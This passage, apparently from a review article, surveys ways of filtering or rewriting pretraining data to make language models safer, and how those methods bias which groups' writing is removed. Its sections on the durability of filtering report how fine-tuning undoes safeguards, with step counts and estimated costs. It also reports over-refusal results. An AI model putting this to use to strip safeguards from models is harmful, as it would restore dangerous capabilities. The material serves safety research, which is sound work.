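A third approach keeps the harmful words but changes what the model learns from them. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) let a model read toxic sentences without training it to predict them. Suppose a thread contains an insult followed by a moderator's warning. Ordinary training rewards the model for predicting both. With this method, the insult doesn't count towards the training loss, but the model can still use it to predict the warning, and so can still learn what the insult means.

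A stricter version also penalises the model for giving toxic tokens a high probability p. For those tokens, it maximises log(1 − p) instead of the usual log p.

Wang and colleagues continued training a one-billion-parameter Olmo model on about four billion tokens, roughly 5% of which came from toxic Reddit documents. Compared with a model trained on the same text in the usual way, both versions recognised toxic comments better and wrote much less toxic text. The advantage remained after training on general instructions. Adding only the non-toxic sentences from Reddit did not improve recognition, so the gain did not come simply from training on more forum posts. The stricter version also became worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, which suggests it had learned to avoid the forum's style as well as its insults.

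Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, combine this idea with rewriting. They argue that a model trained on fully rewritten pages never sees a harmful opening, although users will give it many. Their method keeps the original opening and rewrites only the next 128 tokens, so the model is trained to continue a harmful opening safely.

Models with 1.4 billion parameters were trained from scratch on text chosen for its unsafe content. Their average safety score was 85.2 with the original continuations and 96.7 with the rewritten ones. It reached 97.5 when a stronger model also judged the outputs of the model being trained. Rewriting alone hardly changed writing quality, but adding the judge improved it a great deal.

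In a separate experiment on an existing model, further training on a cleaner corpus barely changed the safety score (77.0 compared with 76.9), while the full method raised it to 91.1. This fits Tice and colleagues' finding that adding good examples does more than removing bad text. High safety scores need careful interpretation, however, because one of Tan and colleagues' variants ended up producing strings of meaningless words, which they describe as safe.

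### What rewriting costs

Rewriting harmful pages makes the new model depend on the older model that rewrites them. Maini and colleagues rejected Llama 3.1 8B as a scorer because Llama models often gave harmless pages a harm score of 4 or 5, including an article about motorised sunglasses that opened with a joke about the earth ending in a ball of fire. They still used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite the harmful pages. Tan and colleagues' Llama model refused to rewrite unsafe text until they trained it for the task.

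A rewritten page can also lose facts it was supposed to keep. Maini and colleagues print an example based on a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. According to the caption, such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that people did hurtful things because of racism. This version is kinder, but the part printed in the paper omits the town, the year and the trade in souvenirs.

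The rewriting model may pass on its own biases too. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* tested both deleting toxic sentences and having Llama 3.3 70B rewrite them. Rewriting slightly improved performance but reduced social bias much less than deletion did. The paper suggests that rewriting may have imported Llama's style and biases into the corpus. The test measured bias, not compliance with harmful requests, so the result doesn't contradict the attack success rates above.

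A hundred billion tokens generated by one model from 12 prompts will probably also be less varied than the pages they replace, and the ablations do not measure this. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), however, presents evidence that a general-purpose model can detoxify a dataset while keeping it diverse and informative. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), Shao, Wang and colleagues rewrite only the toxic parts of a document, which preserves more of the author's voice but adds none of the context that Maini and colleagues consider important.

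Scoring and rewriting pages takes substantial computation compared with training a small model. Writing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. At those rates, producing 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about a quarter as much computation as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. If the 7-billion-parameter scorer read the entire corpus, that alone would take more computation than the training. The computation for scoring and rewriting does not grow with the size of the model being trained, so it would matter less to a large developer training bigger models.

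#### Refusing too much

A model that has read millions of refusals may start to refuse harmless requests. The scorers' false alarms could add to this by attaching warnings to ordinary subjects. Maini and colleagues tested 300 harmless requests on controversial topics and found no increase in refusals, although they mention a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal in their introduction. Sam and colleagues found that starting earlier made models slightly more willing to answer ordinary requests under normal sampling, but slightly less so with SafeBeam.

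*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) rewrote the responses in the training examples that most influenced refusals in OLMo2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. This strengthened refusals on several safety tests far more reliably than deleting examples did. It also noticeably lowered the model's score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses safe questions that merely sound dangerous.

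### Newer and larger tests

No published study seems to have repeated the full method on a model of commercial size. Labelling has been tried on larger models than rewriting has. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google obtained good results on toxicity with PaLM 2, a large commercial model from 2023, by labelling only a fraction of its pretraining text.

Several papers from autumn 2026 look for ways to get the benefit without pretraining from scratch. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) adds safety data in a stage between pretraining and post-training, using models that include Qwen3 at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The gains lasted through later training on general data, and the method outperformed two others that also add safety data before fine-tuning. If this holds for larger models, a developer could add safety data to an existing base model.

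*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) transfers SafeLM's safety to SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size, by training SmolLM2 with SafeLM as its teacher. The student kept its safety better through later training on mathematics than a version of SmolLM2 with normal safety post-training. It was also substantially more useful than SafeLM. Safety pretraining may reduce usefulness in ways that the nine benchmarks did not detect, or the only reason may be that SafeLM had a much shorter training run than SmolLM2.

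*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained a model to associate unsafe behaviour with a special "quarantine" token, which made the model less likely to misbehave when the token was absent. Associating the token with harmless topics also helped, though less, so part of a tag's benefit may not depend on the text it marks. More training data did not always make the model safer, across a range from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens.

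All these methods assume that the facts on a harmful page are worth keeping and that only their presentation is harmful. That assumption is reasonable for a racist account of a historical event, but wrong for a page with a working method for making a pathogen more dangerous, because a rewrite that kept the facts would also keep the method.

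## Can filtering keep dangerous knowledge out of a model?

Deletion makes more sense for pages that describe a specialised method than for pages that contain insults. A model can form an insult from ordinary words, but a precise laboratory fact may appear on only a few pages, and a model that never sees them is unlikely to work it out from other text.

Pages that contain dangerous knowledge are mostly research papers, lessons and technical documentation, which toxicity filters keep and quality filters often favour. A developer who wants to keep that knowledge out of a model therefore needs a separate filter that looks for particular subjects.

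### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built such a filter for *Deep Ignorance*, a project of the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They targeted "proxy" knowledge rather than truly dangerous information. Proxy knowledge is published biology that is fairly harmless in itself but closely related to biological weapons. A public multiple-choice test called WMDP-Bio covers this material.

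The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on the target subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training text. A classifier then processes the rest to separate documents on the target subject from ordinary biology. Because it processes only the remaining 8% or so, the classifier uses less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

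The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For the first 500 billion, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the total. The last 50 billion tokens contained more instructional and specialised text. For these, filtering with the blocklist alone removed 9.4% of documents, while filtering with both the blocklist and the classifier removed 5.0%, so the classifier cleared almost half of the flagged documents. The researchers chose to err on the side of removing too much.

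A model can do well on WMDP-Bio without any knowledge of biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, and the unfiltered model was trained only until it reached about 50%. The researchers therefore used two stricter versions of the test. One dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other measured the likelihood the model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives.

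The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. On the first, they did much worse than the unfiltered model but slightly better than models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activations when it processes dangerous text. The filtered models did not score clearly lower on general knowledge, common sense or reading.

The larger difference appeared after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, because its weights are free to download. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking.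 Maini and colleagues found the opposite for compliance with harmful requests, where a little training on school mathematics undid most of the protection.

#### Information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use a fact that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt that supplied the relevant information.

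This limit matters more for a model that can search the web, as many assistants now can. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right page might not need the model to repeat its contents. That is true of a single fact, but a capable assistant could also combine facts from many pages and explain them to a beginner, which their test did not measure. They also suggest that a company could make use of the limit by giving a filtered model access to a restricted database only when it serves approved scientists.

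### Knowledge and tendency

Longpre, Li, Maini and their colleagues all found that removing toxic or harmful text had drawbacks, or at least no clear benefit after post-training. To reconcile these results with their own, O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests are tendencies, which a model can show without precise knowledge. The model may need examples of them to learn what to avoid. Scientific facts, however, are precise and come from a small part of the corpus, so removing that part leaves the model little text to learn them from.

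The hypothesis fits the published results, but nobody has tested it directly. The toxicity experiments used smaller models than the knowledge-filtering experiment and measured insults or compliance instead of exam answers. A proper test would remove toxic text from one copy of a corpus and technical text from another, train a model on each, and put both through the same post-training and attacks. O'Brien and colleagues have come closest so far. They checked Maini and colleagues' models and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

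Adding text worked well for Tice and colleagues, but it seems less effective at keeping knowledge out of a model. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with false information about the target subject, hoping that the model would learn the errors instead of the facts. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents still taught the model enough about the subject to guess better.

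### Narrow filters, small effects

Researchers at Anthropic obtained a weaker result with a filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared pairs of models, one trained on filtered text and the other on the same amount of unfiltered text. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing gets 25%, so the filter removed a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing:

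(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.33.

The filtered model was not significantly worse than the unfiltered one at prose, code, mathematics or ordinary chemistry and biology. But even the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the filtered subject, so the test provides little evidence about how filtering would affect a more knowledgeable model.

On synthetic test documents, the most accurate classifier was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to apply written rules. But when Chen and colleagues used it to double-check a smaller classifier's decisions on real pages, the filter stopped working, and the model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered text. They suggest that real pages differ too much from the synthetic ones. A developer who tests a filter only on synthetic examples could easily miss this failure.

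OpenAI's results were even less encouraging. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that halving several biology-related datasets had no substantial effect on an open-weight model's biology scores. They inferred this from a comparison with another OpenAI model.

One explanation is that a model can learn a subject from whatever pages remain. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from the published studies that removing a whole scientific field gives more durable protection than removing a niche topic. Casper and O'Brien also led *Deep Ignorance*, so this conclusion is not independent, but the results above agree with it. The conclusion also means that a filter may have to remove a lot of useful science to be effective.

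### Removing words instead of pages

A filter can remove more of a field's content, and discard less unrelated text, if it works on units smaller than whole documents. Suppose a 1,000-word guide to hiking in the tropics includes 40 words about treating malaria, and a developer wants a model that knows no medicine. A document-level filter must either delete the whole guide or keep the medical advice, but a token-level filter can remove only the 40 words.

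Models do learn from short passages like this. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French although it was trained on English pages, apparently from French phrases quoted in them. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

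To find medical tokens, they trained a small classifier that uses the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" can mean an illness or a computer program. They tested two treatments. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them, which is how Wang and colleagues treated toxic sentences. In removal, a placeholder replaces the tokens, so the model neither reads them nor learns to predict them.

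When token filtering and document filtering reduced medical ability equally, the models trained with token filtering were better at biology. The gap between the methods was wide in the largest models, at 1.8 billion parameters. With token removal, the model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. Models trained on filtered text scored close to chance on two medical exams, and token filtering reduced biology accuracy only slightly.

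Token filtering also did not make refusals harder to teach, although the results on toxicity might suggest it would. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

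Rathi and Radford think the model only has to detect that a question contains unfamiliar material. Recognising toxicity is harder, because toxic sentences are made of words that also appear many times in harmless training text. Consistent with this, their filtered models could distinguish medicine from other subjects but had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse a whole field, but probably not to refuse one part of it and discuss another.

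The method depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford switched some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate by removing more text, but the model then learns everything else somewhat less well.

### Filtering viral proteins

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a less favourable result for protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one such model, ESM-2, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Biologists use these models for research, and developers often release the weights. Some developers already leave viral data out of training as a precaution.

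The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Their broadest filter removed these proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the entries. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins but performed about the same on other proteins. On one standard prediction task, scaling from the smallest model to the largest improved the filtered models only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

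Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, which would cost 47 to 79 dollars if rented at 4 dollars an hour. Fine-tuning also made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins.

Filtering had a larger effect on bigger models and was also harder to undo in them. Each model was trained only once, so the exact trend is uncertain, but Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect of size in experiments on text. In their paper, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, filtering removed more knowledge of the target subject as language models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from learning language in general, which it can do just as well from filtered text, while a larger model gains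 more from specialised pages and so loses more without them.

These tests measure how well a model predicts biological data, not whether it could help anyone cause harm. Scale, an AI company, reports a similar outcome for Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA. According to Scale, knowledge that the developers tried to filter out may persist in the model, and common techniques can recover it.

### Why do the studies differ on durability?

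The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* and the protein study are more alike than descriptions of their results suggest. When *Deep Ignorance* was released, Casper said in a University of Oxford statement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The protein study calls filtering "not durable".

At six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about

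6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million = 13 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Recovering the largest protein model took 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸. By this measure, recovery took at least as long as the language model's published test. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single attack of the kind in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, and reversing its filter less than $100.

The studies differ mainly in what they compare filtering with. O'Brien and colleagues compare it with post-training safeguards, which are much easier to undo, while Maiwald and colleagues compare it with what an attacker could afford. Both comparisons are fair. O'Brien and colleagues themselves write that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more.

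They argue that obtaining the data would be the real obstacle. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Protein sequences, by contrast, are mostly public, so Maiwald and colleagues reasonably excluded the cost of finding them from their estimate. The effect of filtering may therefore last longer when the removed text is scarce or needs an expert to select it. But if the text came from an ordinary web crawl, other people can download the same crawl and search for it.

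The third reason is that the studies define recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the fifth of a corpus most related to medicine. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers a model trained on the rest needed to learn from before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table compares their results with those of the other two studies.

| Study and treatment | Parameters | Fine-tuning tokens | What the test measures |
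| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Deep Ignorance*, filtering | 6.9 billion | Substantial resistance up to 305 million | Answers to biology questions |
| Maiwald and colleagues, filtering | 3 billion | Roughly 800 million to 1.3 billion for recovery | Prediction of viral proteins |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering | 1 billion | 0.10 million for recovery | Prediction of medical papers |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | 1 billion | 2.09 million for recovery | Prediction of medical papers |

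A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, too little to teach much medicine. The model probably learned the style and vocabulary of medical papers, which was enough to match an unfiltered model that had not been fine-tuned on such text. Answering exam questions requires facts that the fine-tuning text may state only once. The match after a hundred thousand tokens is therefore weak evidence that medical knowledge is so easy to restore, although it does show that how robust a filter looks can depend on the test.

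The same problem affects comparisons with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as a leading unlearning method, while token removal took 13 times as many. *Deep Ignorance* reports a much larger advantage for document filtering, more than tenfold over post-training safeguards. Rathi and Radford, like Glarou and Jaggi, measured how well the model predicted medical text.

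#### Making removal last longer

For the suppression in the table's last row, Glarou and Jaggi followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one that lowered the probability the model gave to some of the removed medical text. This had little effect on general text, though the model did somewhat worse on biology questions than with filtering alone. It raised the number of tokens needed for recovery about twentyfold, and the benefit grew with model size. Even so, two million tokens is a small dataset, and anyone who could fine-tune the model at all could train on that many.

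A company that keeps its model's weights private has less need for filtering, since outsiders cannot fine-tune the model freely. Its harder problem is that some users have good reasons to want the knowledge. Vaccine researchers, for example, need virology. Casper and colleagues note that it is unclear whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also weakening the skills defenders need.

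Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM, is designed so that developers don't have to choose between these users. It adds a small module to the network for each sensitive field and trains that module on the field's documents, while limiting how much the rest of the network learns from them. The developer can then switch a module off for the public and on for approved users. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off gave nearly the same result as filtering the field's documents out of the training data, without a separate training run for each group of users.

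GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. When half of the documents had no label, a filtered model predicted text from the excluded fields as well as an unfiltered model given 85% of the training, so filtering had very little effect. With GRAM, the figure was 60%, apparently because a module that already specialises in a field also learns much of what the unlabelled documents contain about it. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether the separation persists after post-training.

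## Whose writing do the filters remove?

Filters for pornography and abuse also remove some harmless pages, such as a clinic's advice on safe sex, just as a filter for weapons-related biology removes some ordinary biology. They wrongly remove text more often when it is about women or sexual minorities, or when it is written in some dialects of English.

### Words that are harmful only in some contexts

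C4's word list was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words. A false alarm there blocks one suggestion, but in C4 it deletes a whole page. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

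The filter was more likely to delete pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample the researchers read, 22% of the deleted pages with the word "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of the deleted pages were about same-sex relationships, including marriage.

Dodge and colleagues also estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on tweets. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, compared with 6.2% of those in English associated with white Americans.

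The 42% figure is uncertain because the dialect model behind it often mislabels text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) applied the same model to C4 and had three native speakers of African American English check a sample. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts where the model was 50 to 60% confident, but in only 23% where it was at least 90% confident. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. A separate program that detects grammatical features of the dialect, such as the missing "is" in "he at home", found every feature less often after filtering. The list therefore does seem to remove text in the dialect, although the exact rate is unknown.

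Toxicity classifiers can make the same mistake without a word list. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the labelled comments that classifiers learn from. The people who label them are often unfamiliar with African American English and mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so a classifier learns to associate words such as "gay" and "Muslim" with abuse.

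The 2026 audit *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* looked at sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's word list flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These percentages are high because the sample contains only flagged sentences. The gap was less than three percentage points for the two classifiers in the audit, so the word list seems to be the main problem.

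### One style as the standard

A quality classifier learns what counts as good writing from its reference texts. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and used it to score 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools or from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas.

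Subject and style both affected the filter's scores. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by about 5 points. News sites supply much of the Reddit-linked text among the filter's references, so a student who writes like a newspaper reporter scores higher than one who writes "I". The scores also did not match ratings of factual accuracy or literary awards.

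*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. It tested ten filters, some for quality and some for whether a page is in English. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of the Asian pages were partly in another language, and others were in English but had names that the filter misread. Differences in subject did not fully explain the gap.

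Quality filters also gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations. When Lucy and colleagues used a filter like GPT-3's to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, it removed a third of the home inspectors' pages.

Some results don't fit the idea that filters favour polished, official prose. Lucy and colleagues expected organisations to score better than individuals and found the opposite. Deas and colleagues found that 13 of 16 filters gave lower average scores to African American English than to mainstream white English, but two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference. The educational classifier behind FineWeb-Edu may have a stronger effect on African American English. The dialect model classified 0.03% of FineWeb's documents as African American English, but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's. Both figures include the model's errors.

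### Mentions of named people

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how often filters removed mentions of people, by gender and origin. They took five samples of about 103,000 documents each from an August 2024 crawl and used Wikidata, a public database, to look up the people named in them. "Post-colonial" in their study covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

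| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity Check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Wikipedia-based quality filter | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
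| WebText-based quality filter | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed text mentioning women at a higher rate than text mentioning men of the same origin, except for one tie. The quality filters removed text mentioning men at a higher rate, and they affected the gender balance more because they removed much more text. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions in the unfiltered samples. By the table's figures, that share falls to 21.2% after C4's word list but rises to 22.1% after the Wikipedia-based filter and 24.7% after the WebText-based one. The imbalance already in the crawl is much larger than any these filters add.

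Occupations help to explain why the word lists and toxicity classifiers remove more women. Among Western women, these filters removed "pornographic actor" most often, although it is not one of the group's five most common occupations. Among post-colonial women, "model" was one of the five occupations removed most often but not one of the five most common. The men they removed had much the same occupations as men in general.

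The study covers only people famous enough to be in Wikidata, where men and Westerners are overrepresented. Because it counts the people written about rather than the writers, it can't show whether the filters remove more writing by women. The word list also matches the name "Dick", which may have inflated the removal rate for men and made the gap between women and men for sexual content look smaller than it is.

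### Effects on trained models

Removing some groups' writing more often than others' is a safety problem if it makes a model worse at understanding some of its users. An assistant that misreads a dialect could miss a sign that the writer is in danger. A moderation model could mistake friends' banter for abuse, or fail to recognise abuse aimed at a group that rarely appears in its training text.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing documents that Perspective scored as toxic. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. When models continued each non-toxic opening 25 times, this filter cut the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation from 44% to 17%. But filtering also made the models disproportionately worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text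 in their dialects.

Human raters also disagreed more often with Perspective's high scores once strong measures had reduced toxicity. Beyond some point, a stricter filter may improve the score more than safety, while the harm to these groups keeps growing.

Xu and colleagues found a similar effect when they applied four methods that reduce toxicity after pretraining to GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. One method, which steers the model as it generates text, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. People who compared the models' continuations also found a larger loss of quality after openings in African American English than after openings in white-aligned English. None of the four methods filters the pretraining corpus, although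 one, further training on non-toxic comments, is fairly similar to filtering.

The effect on recognising abuse is mostly an inference. Longpre and colleagues found that strict toxicity filtering lowered scores on a difficult hate-speech test, but they did not report whether recognition fell most for the groups whose writing the filter removed. Dodge and colleagues predicted that models trained on C4 would work poorly for minorities but did not train models to test this.

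Finished safety tools can wrongly flag harmless text or miss toxic text more often when it is in dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters that screen prompts for image generators. One wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Another caught a smaller share of toxic content when it was in dialect. These results don't show that filtering pretraining text caused the errors.

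### When removal is intended

Developers want some of this unequal removal. If women appear in pornography more often than men, a filter that accurately removes pornography will remove more mentions of women. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that such removal is not necessarily harmful. Deas and colleagues found that C4's list also removed many texts that reinforced stereotypes of African Americans, as intended, although their three annotators rarely agreed on which texts reinforced them.

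Exclusion can also benefit the writers. Lucy and colleagues point out that some people would rather not have their work in a training corpus. Collecting more of a community's writing without its consent can create privacy risks.

The reply is convincing for pornography but not for the clinic's page or a debate about same-sex marriage. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* gives another example, in which Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts. Two annotators in that study would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text they read. This suggests that a lot of the removal is accidental, although the figure isn't a general error rate, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

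### Remedies

In a 2022 post on its image generator DALL·E 2, OpenAI described removing violent and sexual images from the training data. When given the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on the original data produced more images of men than of women, and one trained on the filtered data produced almost only images of men. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and "man" by 6%.

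OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. It trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, then set

weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image).

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, so it counts as much as four copies. The classifier was deliberately simple, because a more powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad kinds of image that had become rarer. With these weights, the changes for "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1% each, and the model's output became much more like that of the unfiltered model.

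Reweighting brings the data closer to its original balance, including any bias it already had. It also can't restore a kind of page that the filter removed completely. If C4's developers used reweighting to compensate for the lost African American English, each remaining page would need about 1.6 times the weight of a page in white-aligned English (0.938 ÷ 0.58). But the remaining pages are a poor sample of the dialect. Of the C4 texts that contained its features, Deas and colleagues' annotators judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker, and some were companies' social media posts imitating the dialect. Reweighting would also give these imitations more influence.

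Another remedy is to set a separate threshold for each domain, so that a clinic's page is compared with other health pages rather than with encyclopedia articles. *Olmo 3* is the closest tested example. It combined separate topic shares with repeating the better pages more often. In tests with one-billion-parameter models, this repetition worked better than a flat quality cut-off, but the tests measured general performance, not whose writing was removed. Separate thresholds can protect a topic such as sexual health, but a dialect occurs in every topic and could still score badly in all of them.

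Audits by dialect can find that problem before training. *Dolma* tested its language filter on text from nine countries that was known to be English, so every rejection was a mistake. It also checked whether its toxicity classifier flagged some countries' English more often than others'. Dialects within one country are harder to audit because text is rarely labeled by dialect, and the automatic dialect model is unreliable. Native speakers can judge a sample, as they did with 1,054 texts for Deas and colleagues.

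*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* recommends that developers publish how often their word lists flag each group. No developer seems to have done this for a corpus built in 2025 or 2026, and the 2026 audits of pretraining filters used text from a 2024 crawl.
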